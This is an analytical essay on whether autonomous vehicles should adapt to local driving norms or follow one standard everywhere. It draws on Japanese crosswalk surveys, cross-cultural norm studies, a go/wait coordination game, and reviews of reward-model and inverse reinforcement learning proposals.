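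The survey's figures rule out a single trait of obedience that Japanese people show both on foot and when driving. They can't show that drivers in Japan are worse than drivers in France, because the survey has no French counterpart. The rule it covers is also vaguer than the rule against crossing on red, because a driver at a crosswalk has to decide whether the person at the curb means to cross.

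### What drivers say about not stopping

JAF's *「信号機のない横断歩道」に関するアンケート調査結果* (2017) reports an online survey in which 4,965 motorists gave reasons why drivers might not stop at crosswalks without traffic signals. The most common reason, chosen by 44.9%, was that an oncoming car might fail to stop and endanger the pedestrian. The next most common were that no cars were following, so the pedestrian could cross once the car had passed (41.1%), that the driver might not know whether the pedestrian wanted to cross (38.4%), and that the car might be hit from behind (33.5%). Respondents came through JAF's own website, about 86% were men, and nearly half were 60 or older, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

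The Honda article dismisses these reasons as self-centered. That seems too harsh for the first and last, which depend on what other drivers do. Where hardly anyone stops, a driver who does may lead a pedestrian into the path of an oncoming car or get hit from behind, and both dangers shrink as more drivers stop. Drivers did expect others not to stop. In another JAF survey, in June 2016, 86.2% of respondents agreed that many cars failed to stop for people waiting at such crosswalks. When conduct depends on such expectations, a country can move quickly from "pedestrians yield" to "cars yield" once enough drivers change. The national figures since 2018 look like such a move, though they don't show what started it. Proposed explanations for Nagano range from policing to the local schoolchildren's habit of bowing to drivers who stop.

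Drivers also say they stop for pedestrians more often than observers see them stop. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 residents of Ibaraki, which borders Tochigi, 77.0% said that they always or mostly stopped when a pedestrian was near a crosswalk without lights. According to the prefecture's report, *令和７年度ネットリサーチ「歩行者に対する保護意識及び横断歩道における安全な交通行動」に関する調査結果報告書* (2025), 12.2% of the sample didn't drive, so the share among drivers was about 88%. When JAF staff crossed at crosswalks around Japan that year, 56.7% of drivers stopped. The two figures cover different populations and slightly different situations, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of the 31-point gap.

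A planner trained to imitate Japanese drivers in 2018 would have learned to drive past waiting pedestrians about eleven times in twelve. This would have been against the law but normal for drivers, except in Nagano, where most already stopped. In 2026, the same planner would behave differently from most drivers in the country. Developers who wanted their car to act as people do "in Japan" would have had to specify the prefecture, the year, and whether they meant pedestrians or drivers.

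### Honesty when nobody is watching

Traffic offenses happen in public, where other people can see, copy or disapprove of them. *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) studied rule-breaking in private. In the experiment, 2,568 students in 23 countries rolled a die twice inside a cup and reported the first roll. They received as many units of money as the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody else could see the die, so individual lies were undetectable, but lying within a group could be detected from its average. Honest reports would average 2.5 units. If everyone reported the better of the two rolls, which bends the rule but lets people feel almost honest, the average would be 3.47. If everyone lied to get the maximum payment, it would be 5.

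Gächter and Schulz compared the reports with an index of corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud in each country in 2003, when the students were too young to have contributed to any of it. Students from countries with more rule-breaking claimed more money, but averages stayed far below 5 everywhere and came close to 3.47 in many countries. In both corrupt and clean countries, the typical participant lied a little but claimed much less than the maximum. The method reveals little about how honesty varied within a country, because researchers couldn't distinguish an honest report of five from a dishonest one.

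*Cut From the Same Cloth*, by Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2016), reached a different conclusion with another die-rolling task. The researchers tested students and coffee-shop customers in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States. Cheating was limited and similar in all five countries, with no meaningful relationship to corruption. But a study of only five countries could easily have missed a modest correlation of the kind Gächter and Schulz reported, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The most useful finding is that separate groups in each country expected dishonesty to vary between countries, and tended to be especially pessimistic about their own. People, including raters, can therefore be sincere but wrong about what is normal where they live.

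### Tight and loose cultures

*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, Raver and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known attempt to score countries by strictness. It defines a tight culture as one with strong norms and little tolerance for people who depart from them, and a loose culture as one with weak norms and more tolerance. The researchers asked 6,823 people in 33 nations how far they agreed with six statements about their own country, such as that it has many social norms, that others would strongly disapprove of inappropriate behavior, and that people almost always comply with the norms. Pakistan scored as the tightest, at 12.3, and Ukraine as the loosest, at 1.6. Japan scored 8.6 and France 6.3.

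The order of those last two fits what happened at the red lights, but it would have been a poor guide to Japanese drivers in 2011, judging by how often they stopped five years later. One reason is that the six statements combine questions about approval (injunctive norms) with a question about compliance (a descriptive norm), and the two differ at the crosswalk. A country where people strongly agree that drivers ought to stop, but drivers seldom do, would get a middling score that describes neither fact. The statements are also about norms in general, so respondents had to decide for themselves how to weigh funerals, queues and traffic.

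Differences between nations accounted for about 13% of the variation in individual answers. The rest came from differences between people in the same nation and from ordinary questionnaire noise. Harrington and Gelfand (2014), in *Tightness–looseness across the 50 united states*, also found large regional differences, with Mississippi the tightest state and California the loosest. They built the state scores from laws and statistics, such as the use of corporal punishment in schools, so state scores can't be compared with national ones.

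Gelfand and colleagues theorised that societies that have faced wars, disasters, disease or crowding are tighter because they need strong norms to coordinate, and the 33 nations broadly fit this pattern. The pandemic offered a test of the theory. In *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic across 43 countries*, Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024) used answers from 30,431 people before and after the virus arrived. Overall tightness fell slightly, although a few months may be too short to test a theory about change over centuries. The only norm that clearly became stricter was handwashing, which has an obvious use against the disease.

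### What people think should happen to rule-breakers

Tolerance also includes what bystanders may do about a violation. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate how appropriate it would be to confront a violator, avoid them afterwards, or gossip about them. Some of the violations were selfish, such as taking too much from a shared resource, and others were merely odd. In every society, the worse people thought an act was, the more acceptable they found these sanctions.

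Countries differed in the sanctions they favored. People thought gossip more appropriate in countries where they thought physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate. Each country's preferences were fairly consistent from one violation to another, but no country was strict or lenient across all the sanctions. The study used convenience samples with many students, so the ranking of any particular country is uncertain. The pattern across sanctions still matters for driving. Honking is a form of confrontation, so when the drivers behind a car don't honk, they may not mind how it is being driven, or they may live where people complain about bad driving later, at home.

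A larger survey by Eriksson and colleagues, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 combinations of behavior and situation. Where data from about twenty years earlier allowed a comparison, people had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behavior. Societies with a more individualistic morality were likewise more permissive in general, but less so where a behavior seemed likely to bother or harm others. Driving past someone who is waiting to cross could count as harmless or inconsiderate, so one can't predict from a society's general permissiveness what its people think of a car that does it.

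## The case for following the norms of the place

In 2018 most drivers in Nagano stopped for waiting pedestrians, but fewer than one in a hundred did in Tochigi. There are two main reasons to think a driverless car should have driven differently in the two prefectures. Other people can cope more easily with a car that does what they expect, and a community may be entitled to decide its own manners.

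### Predictability, with numbers

Driverless-car researchers tend to stress predictability. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and as other road users expect, which includes following local driving cultures and informal rules. They have in mind places where people's interests clash, such as merges, roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights.

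A small game with invented penalties shows how much expectations can matter. A car and a pedestrian reach a crosswalk at the same time, and each either goes or waits. If both go, they collide or nearly collide, and the penalty is 100. If both wait, they lose a few seconds working out who should move, and the penalty is 1. If only one goes, there is no penalty.

| | Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian waits |
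|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 100 | 0 |
| Car waits | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the pedestrian steps out with probability p. Going then costs an average of 100p, because it goes wrong only if the pedestrian steps out. Waiting costs an average of 1 − p, because it wastes time only if the pedestrian waits too. The car should go only when

100p < 1 − p

that is, when p is below 1/101, or about 1%.

Suppose a self-driving car must decide whether to go or wait when a pedestrian is at the curb. Score the harm as 100 if the car goes and the pedestrian steps out, and as 1 if the car waits and the pedestrian doesn't. In a town where pedestrians nearly always wait for a break in the traffic, the chance of the pedestrian stepping out might be 0.5%. The expected harm is then 0.5 for going and 0.995 for waiting, so the car should go. In a town where pedestrians expect cars to stop, the chance might be 95%. The expected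 harm is then 95 for going and 0.05 for waiting, so the car should wait. Cars that weigh these harms identically should therefore act differently in different places.

If the pedestrian has the same payoffs, stepping out likewise makes sense only when the chance that the car goes is below about 1%. Either arrangement therefore sustains itself once people expect it. If nobody knows which arrangement applies, the game has one other stable outcome, in which the car and the pedestrian each go about 1% of the time and usually both wait. Each then loses an average of 0.99 points per encounter, compared with nothing when everyone knows who goes. A shared expectation saves each of them almost a full point, whichever of them it lets go first, and this is the core of the argument for following local norms.

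Mistakes about the town are much more lopsided. A car loses about half a point if it waits in the town where it should go, but almost 95 if it goes in the town where it should wait. If the car can't tell which town it is in, it should go only when it is about 99.5% sure that pedestrians there wait. So the argument supports bold driving only where the developers know the local habits very well.

The 1% threshold also depends on how bad the outcomes are. If the harm from a collision is set at 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. At a merge, where "both go" may mean only that somebody brakes hard, the harm might be 10, and the threshold rises to about 9%. Local habits can therefore change what a car should do more easily at a merge than at a crosswalk. Even a very large difference in conduct may not change what the car should do. Pedestrians who met a red light crossed far less often in Nagoya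 than in Strasbourg, but even in Nagoya about 6% did. Those rates aren't the chances that someone would step out in front of a given car, since people who cross on red can pick a gap, but if they had been, the car should have waited in both cities.

Real pedestrians also watch the car before deciding whether to cross. In Nagano, 13% of drivers still failed to stop in 2024, so by this calculation nobody there should have stepped out until the car was visibly slowing. The meaning of a signal also varies with the local driving culture. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of research on cooperating driverless cars, gives the example of a flashed headlight, which may mean that the driver is giving way or that the driver intends to go first.

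A more serious objection is that p partly depends on what cars do. Pedestrians wait in the first town because cars don't stop, and a large fleet that drives on because pedestrians wait would help keep them waiting. If a fleet's developers had measured local habits in Japan in 2016 and never updated the setting, its cars would have worked against the later rise in stopping. By 2026 they would also no longer have been predictable.

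### Adapting predictions and adapting values

In the game, p is a prediction and the table of costs expresses the developers' values. Giving the car a different p in each town doesn't change how much a collision counts. Changing the costs is a much bigger step. If the developers decided that hitting a pedestrian mattered less in one country and cut the cost of a collision there from 100 to 10, the threshold would rise to 9%, and the car would drive on when there was a 5% chance of someone stepping out.

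Much of what people want from a locally adapted car requires only better predictions, which few would object to. Values matter when residents disagree about trade-offs, such as how bad it is to make another driver brake or how many seconds of delay justify squeezing into a gap. The one-second difference between German and Japanese participants at the virtual zebra crossing might reflect different values, since the street and the cars were the same for both groups.

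Observers often can't tell from conduct alone whether people's expectations of others or their own preferences have changed. A driver who doesn't stop at a crosswalk may be sure that the pedestrian will wait, or may not much mind the risk. Cooperation is similar. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment, played for money, with 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two-thirds cooperated. Their beliefs about whether others would cooperate, their injunctive norms and their preferences all influenced the choice, but how much each mattered varied between countries. Two countries could therefore have the same rate of cooperation for different reasons.

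A car can also learn local traffic rules without any change in its values. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested this with 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The models, which take both images and text, had to identify the country from clues such as signs and license plates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 97.0% of questions about what was visible in American scenes but only 16.4% for Japanese scenes. When the researchers added the relevant rule to the question, its score on Japanese scenes rose to 82.4%. Models often detected Japan's stop sign, an inverted triangle, without connecting it to the rule.

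Ma and colleagues also trained models to answer without being given the rules. They ran two copies of the same model, gave one the country's rules with the country's name removed, and trained the other to match its answers. Qwen's overall accuracy rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, higher than the 70.3% it had reached with the rules supplied. The untrained models tended to follow whatever rule they received, and their accuracy fell noticeably when that rule didn't fit the scene. A car that got its location wrong could therefore apply the wrong country's law.

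These were small open models, and some of the questions were guessable. Given the rule, one model got 66.4% right without the picture and 72.2% with it. The correct answers also come from a handbook of national traffic rules, so we can learn little about manners from the scores. But they do suggest that some driving that looks culturally clumsy is just ignorance of the local rules.

### A community's own manners

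Predictability is a practical reason to follow local norms, and it would lose its force if people learned to recognize driverless cars and expect them to behave differently from other cars. If a driverless car always stopped, people could predict its behavior once they all knew this. The other argument for local norms would still apply, because it concerns who has the right to decide.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues argue that societies function despite deep disagreements that argument cannot resolve. They suspect that trying to align AI may do more harm than good, because it may inevitably involve one group imposing its values on others. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) concludes from this view that an AI system that breaks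 the rules of a setting has behaved inappropriately for that setting, and that describing this as a failure to match universal human values is unhelpful. It also argues that communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.

This doesn't explain why an outsider, such as a foreign car company, should follow a town's customs. The philosopher Laura Valentini argues in *Respect for persons and the moral force of socially constructed norms* that we owe people respect for how they exercise their agency, including the commitments they make. A law, a custom or a rule of etiquette therefore has moral force if people are committed to it and it doesn't conflict with morality. In a summary of her later book, *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, she adds that obeying must not be too burdensome. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor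 Your Convictions?*, illustrates the view with an atheist who dresses modestly in a religious building. The atheist doesn't share the reasons for the dress code, but on Valentini's account the worshippers' commitment to it is reason enough to comply.

On this view, if the people of a town are committed to letting the elderly cross first, for example, a company that sends driverless cars there has a reason to respect that, even if its own engineers see no point in it. The conditions exclude some local habits, including the dangerous ones. Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, objects that the view produces obligations much weaker than the duty to obey the law seems to be. That weakness is a much smaller problem for a theory of driving manners than for a theory of law, because a weak duty is enough to settle which of two equally safe ways of merging a car should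 use. It probably shouldn't settle more than that.

Valentini's argument and the coordination game support following different kinds of norms. Only conduct and expectations matter in the game, so the car should follow the descriptive norm. Valentini's argument requires a commitment, which is closer to an injunctive norm. The Tochigi drivers who passed waiting pedestrians were breaking the law, and some may have done so only because they feared being hit from behind. Their habit hardly expresses a commitment that a visitor must honor. Predictability may have been a reason to drive on at a Tochigi crosswalk in 2018, but respect for the residents was not. Engineers who want to follow "the norms of the place" therefore have to choose whether to learn from what local people approve of or from what they do. There is a detailed proposal for each.

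### One reward model for each country

In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) propose using human ratings to adapt a general driving model to each country. They assume that a general model already exists that drives well and has learned in simulation, with an ideal set of sensors, to turn what it perceives into a trajectory, meaning a planned path with its timing. Human experts rate trajectories in many scenarios from 0 to 1 for desirability. Engineers fit a separate reward model to each country's ratings and use it to tune the general model. This produces one driving model per country, or per group of similar countries such as the EU. Engineers later adapt each of these to particular vehicles with fewer or cheaper sensors.

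Ullrich and colleagues compare the raters' job to checking a finished Sudoku, which is easier than solving one. An expert may be unable to write down how the law, local courtesy and ethics combine at a busy junction but can still say whether a particular path through it is acceptable. The ratings would also be a record that people without technical training could inspect. The reward model would keep the standards for acceptable driving separate from the driving software, which changes at a different speed. Engineers could replace the software without collecting new ratings, or collect new ratings after a change in the law without redesigning the software. If a car in one country met a dangerous situation that could arise anywhere, developers would add it to the training of every country's model.

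The proposal is a concept, and Ullrich and colleagues report no experiments. They say that defensive driving works well among cautious drivers and badly among aggressive ones, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. They also leave several practical questions open:

- How should raters see a trajectory? A view from above and a view from the driver's seat could make the same gap look quite different.
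- How many scenarios and trajectories does a valid reward model for one country need?
- What does it cost to build and maintain one, and who is responsible for it?
- How similar must two countries be to share a reward model, and is a country the right unit at all?

In the coordination game, experts from the two towns could also rate the same action differently despite having the same values. Suppose they agree on how bad each outcome would be, and both are shown a car approaching a pedestrian who is standing at the curb. The expert from the town where pedestrians wait would give a higher rating to the car driving on, while the expert from the town where they step out would give a higher rating to the car waiting. Engineers would end up with two different reward models and might conclude that the towns had different values, when only the pedestrians' habits differed. If those habits later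 changed, the ratings would be out of date even though nobody's values had changed.

Ullrich and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of adaptation, suggesting both interchangeable modules that predict pedestrians' behavior in each region and tuning of the car's overall conduct. But ratings collected this way would already reflect local expectations of what pedestrians will do. Showing raters what the pedestrian goes on to do, or telling them how likely each outcome is, could make their ratings reflect mainly how they weigh the outcomes.

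Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this idea on language models in *CRISP*. They collected 1,636 cultural norms from existing datasets and had AI agents turn them into 4,192 questions about social situations in 19 cultures, without stating the norms. Several language models answered the questions, and an AI evaluator given the relevant norm scored the answers. Yuan and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to pairs of answers. They used one reward model for all 19 cultures, with each question's culture as an input. This approach might also suit driving, since a single model could use what different countries' ratings have in common.

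When this reward model picked the best of 16 answers, its picks averaged 3.92 on a 5-point scale, against 3.60 for random picks and 3.83 for the best general-purpose reward model, which was more than 17 times larger. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from fitting the AI scorer's preferences, because the test set used the same kind of AI scoring as the training data. On a separate benchmark with its own scoring method, the reward model's picks still beat random ones, 60.2 to 56.9, while every general-purpose reward model did slightly worse than random. Tuning a small language model to the new reward model raised the language model's average score from 3.27 to 3.69.

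The results show that one reward model can learn to tell cultures apart and that a language model can learn from it. It is less clear whether people in the 19 cultures would be happier with the answers. Human annotators agreed with the AI evaluator about as well as they agreed with each other, but the training scores came from the evaluator and from norms that others had already written down. Informal driving norms are seldom written down, so a developer of driverless cars would probably need local raters, which Yuan and colleagues did not use.

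### Refitting twelve weights

Local ratings and recordings of local traffic are both expensive. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to manage with very few recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a set of rewards that would explain observed behavior. Lu and colleagues divide this explanation into a part that all drivers share, which they call the driving archetype, and a part that varies by culture.

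The value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w

Here Ψ is the archetype, a neural network that describes the expected consequences of an action with 12 numbers. Later consequences count for less. The culture, w, is a list of 12 weights. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

An invented example with two numbers instead of 12 shows how this works. Suppose that merging now scores 3 for progress and 1 for room to spare, and that holding back scores 1 for progress and 4 for room. With both weights at 1, merging is worth 4 and holding back is worth 5, so the car holds back. If the weight on progress is 2, merging is worth 7 and holding back 6, so the car merges. The description of the two actions is the same in both cases. (In the real model the 12 numbers have no such labels, and nobody can simply read off what a culture values.)

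Lu and colleagues first set all 12 weights to 1 and trained the archetype on a full set of recordings from German highways. The network received a vehicle's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to hit each other at their present speeds) in eight directions, and learned to output the acceleration that the human driver had chosen. The researchers then froze the archetype and refitted only the weights. A small sample can be enough to adjust so few numbers, and they used 1.33% of a Chinese dataset or 2.2% of an American one.

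For comparison, they trained a standard network for sequences, known as an LSTM, from scratch on 30% or 80% of the local data. They also ran the German model in the other two countries without refitting it. In 100 randomly chosen cases, they measured how far each model's times to collision were from those of the human drivers:

| Root-mean-square error in time to collision | China | United States |
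|---|---|---|
| German archetype, refitted weights | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| German archetype, German weights | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| LSTM, 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| LSTM, 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

Refitting the weights cut the error by about two-thirds in China and by more than 90% in the United States, and the refitted model beat an LSTM trained on far more local data. Lu and colleagues say this reduced the need for local data by up to 98.67%.

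That figure overstates the method's advantage, because the refitted model had already learned from all the German recordings, while the LSTM had to learn how to drive from the local sample alone. A fairer comparison would use an LSTM trained on the German data and then adjusted with the same 1.33% of the Chinese data. Without that test, nobody can say how much of the advantage comes from separating archetype from culture and how much comes from the earlier training on German data. The choice of 30% also matters, because with all of the local data the LSTM came within 0.01 of the true rate of lane changing in both countries.

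Some of the reported numbers also need checking. In two detailed examples, one Chinese and one American, the refitted model's average acceleration errors are identical to four decimal places in both directions, which looks like a copying mistake.

A deeper problem is that the 12 weights may reflect traffic conditions as well as how people prefer to drive. The German vehicles mostly traveled at 54 to 162 kilometers per hour, while speeds in the Chinese and American data were mostly below 90. The Chinese dataset's creators presented it as useful for developing systems that drive in traffic jams. Lu and colleagues sorted drivers into conservative, moderate and aggressive thirds by speed and acceleration, and the conservative third in China averaged 2.3 meters per second, or about 8 kilometers per hour. Nobody drives that slowly on a highway out of caution, so these drivers were stuck in traffic.

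The refitted weights may therefore describe congestion as much as culture. Lu and colleagues leave road infrastructure and traffic rules out of the study. A simple check would be to fit the weights to free-flowing German traffic and then refit them to a German traffic jam. If they changed as much as they did between Germany and China, it would be wrong to say that they describe a culture.

Even with matched roads, the method would learn only the descriptive norm, because it rewards the model for copying what drivers did. It also can't separate drivers' values from their predictions about other drivers. If local drivers leave short gaps because they know that others will make room, the weights will make it look as if local drivers prefer short gaps.

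Industry results give some support to the broader claim that most of driving is common to all countries and that local differences are small. Wayve (2025), a British developer of driving software, tested a single model in 90 cities across Europe, North America and Asia, under human supervision, without retraining it or writing region-specific code. According to the trade site EVMagz, the company doubled its system's performance in Japan within a month with only 1% of local data. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that 500 hours of American driving brought the system close to its British standard, and that training on British, American and German data together worked better in every region than training on local data alone.

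These are the company's own figures, and UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) notes that the doubling refers to an internal metric. They measure how well the car drives, and a car that drives well could still seem rude to people in Tokyo. But they do show that a single model can recognize where it is from the road and adjust its driving, so a company may be following many local norms without a separate model for each country.

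### How people treat a driverless car

Local drivers might treat a self-driving car differently from a human driver even if it drove just as they do. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play a game for money with either a human or an AI, and compared them with 604 people who had played the same games in the United States. In one of the two games, the Trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

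When a human first player had trusted them, 66% of second players in Japan and 75% in the United States chose to share. When the first player was an AI, 56% shared in Japan and only 34% in the United States. Americans were more willing to take advantage of the AI. Low expectations do not explain this, because Americans did not expect the AI to be less cooperative, and the second players already knew that it had trusted them. Americans who took advantage of the AI reported an average guilt of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 among people in Japan who did the same.

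The other game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each earns more by being selfish, whatever the other does. Karpus and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching each other where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. They can pass if both slow down, but a driver who expects the other to slow down can push through and force the other to brake. Americans cooperated with humans 49% of the time and with AIs 36% of the time, while in Japan the figures were 41% and 42%. The contrast between the countries was not statistically reliable in this game.

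The evidence that people in Japan treat AIs and humans alike is weaker than it looks. Japanese participants cooperated somewhat less with AIs than with humans in the Trust game, and even with both games combined, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. The finding that they exploited AIs less than Americans did is better supported, at least in the Trust game. The games also differ from traffic because the AI's points went to nobody and exploiting it carried no physical risk. A driverless taxi usually has a passenger who loses time when someone cuts in, and the person cutting in could be hit. Karpus and colleagues suggest that driverless taxis may catch on in Tokyo before New York, but acknowledge that this depends on whether the games predict how people behave on the road. They collected the Japanese answers in 2021, when few people had dealt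 with such cars.

If Americans do treat driverless cars this way, it would directly affect the coordination game. Suppose that on some street pedestrians step out in front of 0.5% of human drivers but 3% of cars that they recognize as driverless. A human driver should go, but a driverless car with the same values should wait, because its expected loss is 3 if it goes and 0.97 if it waits. If it copied the human drivers around it, it would go. And once pedestrians noticed that it always waited, they would have a reason to step out even more often. Its developers therefore can't get the right p from recordings of human traffic. They would have to measure how people in each country respond to the car itself, and keep measuring as people get used to it.

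## The case for one standard everywhere

A driverless car that adapts well to local conduct will also adapt to conduct that kills people. The case for one standard everywhere starts from the premise that a pedestrian's life is worth the same in every country. On this view, the chance that someone steps out can differ between two towns in the coordination game, but the penalty for hitting them must be the same, even if the residents of one town seem to tolerate more danger. The case also depends on the empirical claims that some local habits kill people and that a machine that copies those habits helps to keep them going.

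### Road deaths by country

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) press release. Deaths per head of population have fallen by 21% since 2011, but iRAP's *WHO new data* shows that the number of deaths fell by only 9%. WHO's *Global status report on road safety 2023* (2023) reports that nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries.

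The differences between individual countries are enormous. The first five rates below are WHO estimates reproduced in IndexMundi's *Mortality caused by road traffic injury (per 100,000 people)*, and the last three are official counts from Transport Scotland's *Fatality rates per capita*:

| Country | Road deaths per 100,000 people | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | 64.6 | 2019 |
| Zimbabwe | 41.2 | 2019 |
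| Thailand | 32.2 | 2019 |
| Vietnam | 30.6 | 2019 |
| Malaysia | 22.5 | 2019 |
| Japan | 2.6 | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 2023 |
| Norway | 2.0 | 2023 |

At the rate IndexMundi gives for Thailand, about 3,200 people in a city of ten million would die on the roads each year, compared with 200 at Norway's rate. Estimates and official counts aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain a sixteenfold difference.

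Driving habits alone can't explain the differences in road deaths either. Stobbe (2026), in *Road deaths have declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries*, reports research that found higher rates of road injury in high-income countries, although most deaths happen elsewhere. Seat-belt laws and air bags, which help people survive crashes, are more common in rich countries. Japan gives another reason not to infer habits from death rates. OECD's *Road safety* lists it among the countries that at least halved their road deaths between 2010 and 2021, yet in 2016 very few Japanese drivers stopped for pedestrians at crosswalks without lights.

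The evidence is more direct for some habits. According to the OECD, a correctly worn helmet cuts a motorcyclist's risk of death by more than 40%, but only 52% of riders in Thailand wear one, compared with 98% in Nepal. Drink-driving accounts for about a tenth of road deaths worldwide. A driverless car won't copy either habit from local drivers, but it could learn to speed, follow too closely or drive past people waiting to cross. These habits do more harm on worse roads, and WHO reports that nearly 80% of the roads assessed fell short of a three-star rating for pedestrian safety.

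The claim about permanence depends on how many cars copy local drivers. The share of Japanese drivers who stopped at those crosswalks rose from 7.6% in 2016 to 61.1% in 2026. Suppose 30% of the cars had been driverless and had kept copying the drivers of 2016. Even if human drivers had changed just as much, the overall share in 2026 would have been about 45%. Human drivers would probably have changed less, since many cited other drivers' conduct as a reason for not stopping. If the driverless cars had always stopped instead, the overall share in 2016 would have been about 35%, a level Japan reached only after 2021. The developers of a large fleet therefore influence the local norm whether or not they copy it.

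### What 18 experts said

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They asked which factors should guide how a car plans a maneuver, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance, comfort and adaptation to local culture.

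A social scientist in the Netherlands argued for adapting to local custom, saying that yielding practices and assumptions about right of way differ between regions and that cars should recognize this. Dutch and American cyclists may care equally about avoiding harm, the scientist added, and still behave differently at pedestrian crossings. A safety consultant in the United States warned that the car should keep obeying the rules even where human drivers routinely ignore them, as at roundabouts.

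However, the consultant also thought a car should match the speed of the traffic around it, even if this meant breaking the posted limit, when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. The two answers are consistent if the underlying standard is safety. A car may then break a rule when obeying it would add to the danger, but not just because everyone else breaks it.

Suryana and colleagues also described a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting, a double yellow line forbids overtaking, and the opposite lane is empty. Only one expert, a specialist in automated vehicle law, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said that it should cross the line, because following would disrupt traffic, frustrate people or make the cyclist uncomfortable. Another expert treated rules unevenly, saying that staying behind the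 cyclist would look stupid to human drivers but that cars should stop at red lights even when there was no danger, out of respect for shared norms.

Eighteen interviews can show what reasons specialists give, but not how common each opinion is, and the findings on local custom rest almost entirely on the two people described above. The participants also came from few countries. The text mentions seven countries, but the participant table lists only the Netherlands (seven people), the United States (six), Britain (four) and Israel (one). Nobody in the table was from a low- or middle-income country, where most of the world's road deaths occur.

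### Hypernorms and moral free space

Multinational companies faced a similar problem long before driverless cars. A company that applies its home country's rules everywhere may violate reasonable local customs, and one that does whatever its hosts do may pay bribes. In the 1990s, the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee proposed a middle position called integrative social contracts theory.

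The theory combines a hypothetical agreement among all people with the real understandings within particular communities, such as a town or an industry. Freeman and Harris (2009) liken the principles in the hypothetical agreement to those people might choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position in society. Donaldson and Dunfee call these principles hypernorms, which are so fundamental that people can use them to judge all other norms. Within the limits hypernorms set, each community has "moral free space" to settle its own rules. *Can Hypernorms be Justified?* (2015) quotes Donaldson and Dunfee's claim that these limits save the theory from relativism.

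Donaldson and Dunfee recognize a practice as a community's norm only if most members approve of it (an injunctive norm) and a large share of them also follow it (a descriptive norm). A habit therefore doesn't belong in moral free space just because it is common. The habit of Tochigi's drivers in 2018 probably didn't meet both conditions.

Critics have asked where hypernorms come from and whether they forbid enough. *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination* found no hypernorm, in the theory as it then stood, that would condemn even blatant sex discrimination in a country whose norms tolerated it. Scholz, Smith and de los Reyes, in *The enduring potential of justified hypernorms*, try to give hypernorms a firmer basis by deriving them from open discussion. A hypernorm must also be precise enough to tell a self-driving car what to do. Almost everyone would accept a hypernorm about protecting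 life, but every car on the road imposes some risk, and one of the interviewed experts remarked that a car allowed no risk might never move.

### Honking, rolling stops and crosswalks

Honking falls mostly within moral free space. A driverless car could follow local habit by honking before overtaking in Delhi and staying silent in Munich, without treating anyone's life as less valuable. But it should not honk at people on a crosswalk instead of slowing down, because their safety would depend on how fast they got out of the way. In either city, the car should honk if that would prevent a collision.

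Rolling through a stop sign is harder to classify because the danger depends on what the car can see. At 2 meters per second (about 7 kilometers per hour), a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within 1.5 meters. Rolling through at that speed endangers almost no one if the car has a clear view in every direction and nobody is near. If a parked van hides the sidewalk, the car should stop regardless of what local drivers do.

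Even when the car has a clear view, the local habit of rolling through stop signs may not justify doing the same. The law requiring a full stop is also a local norm, and residents who roll through may still disapprove when others do it. Unless most residents approve of the habit, it fails Donaldson and Dunfee's test. Since the car would save only a second or two by rolling through, it should normally stop.

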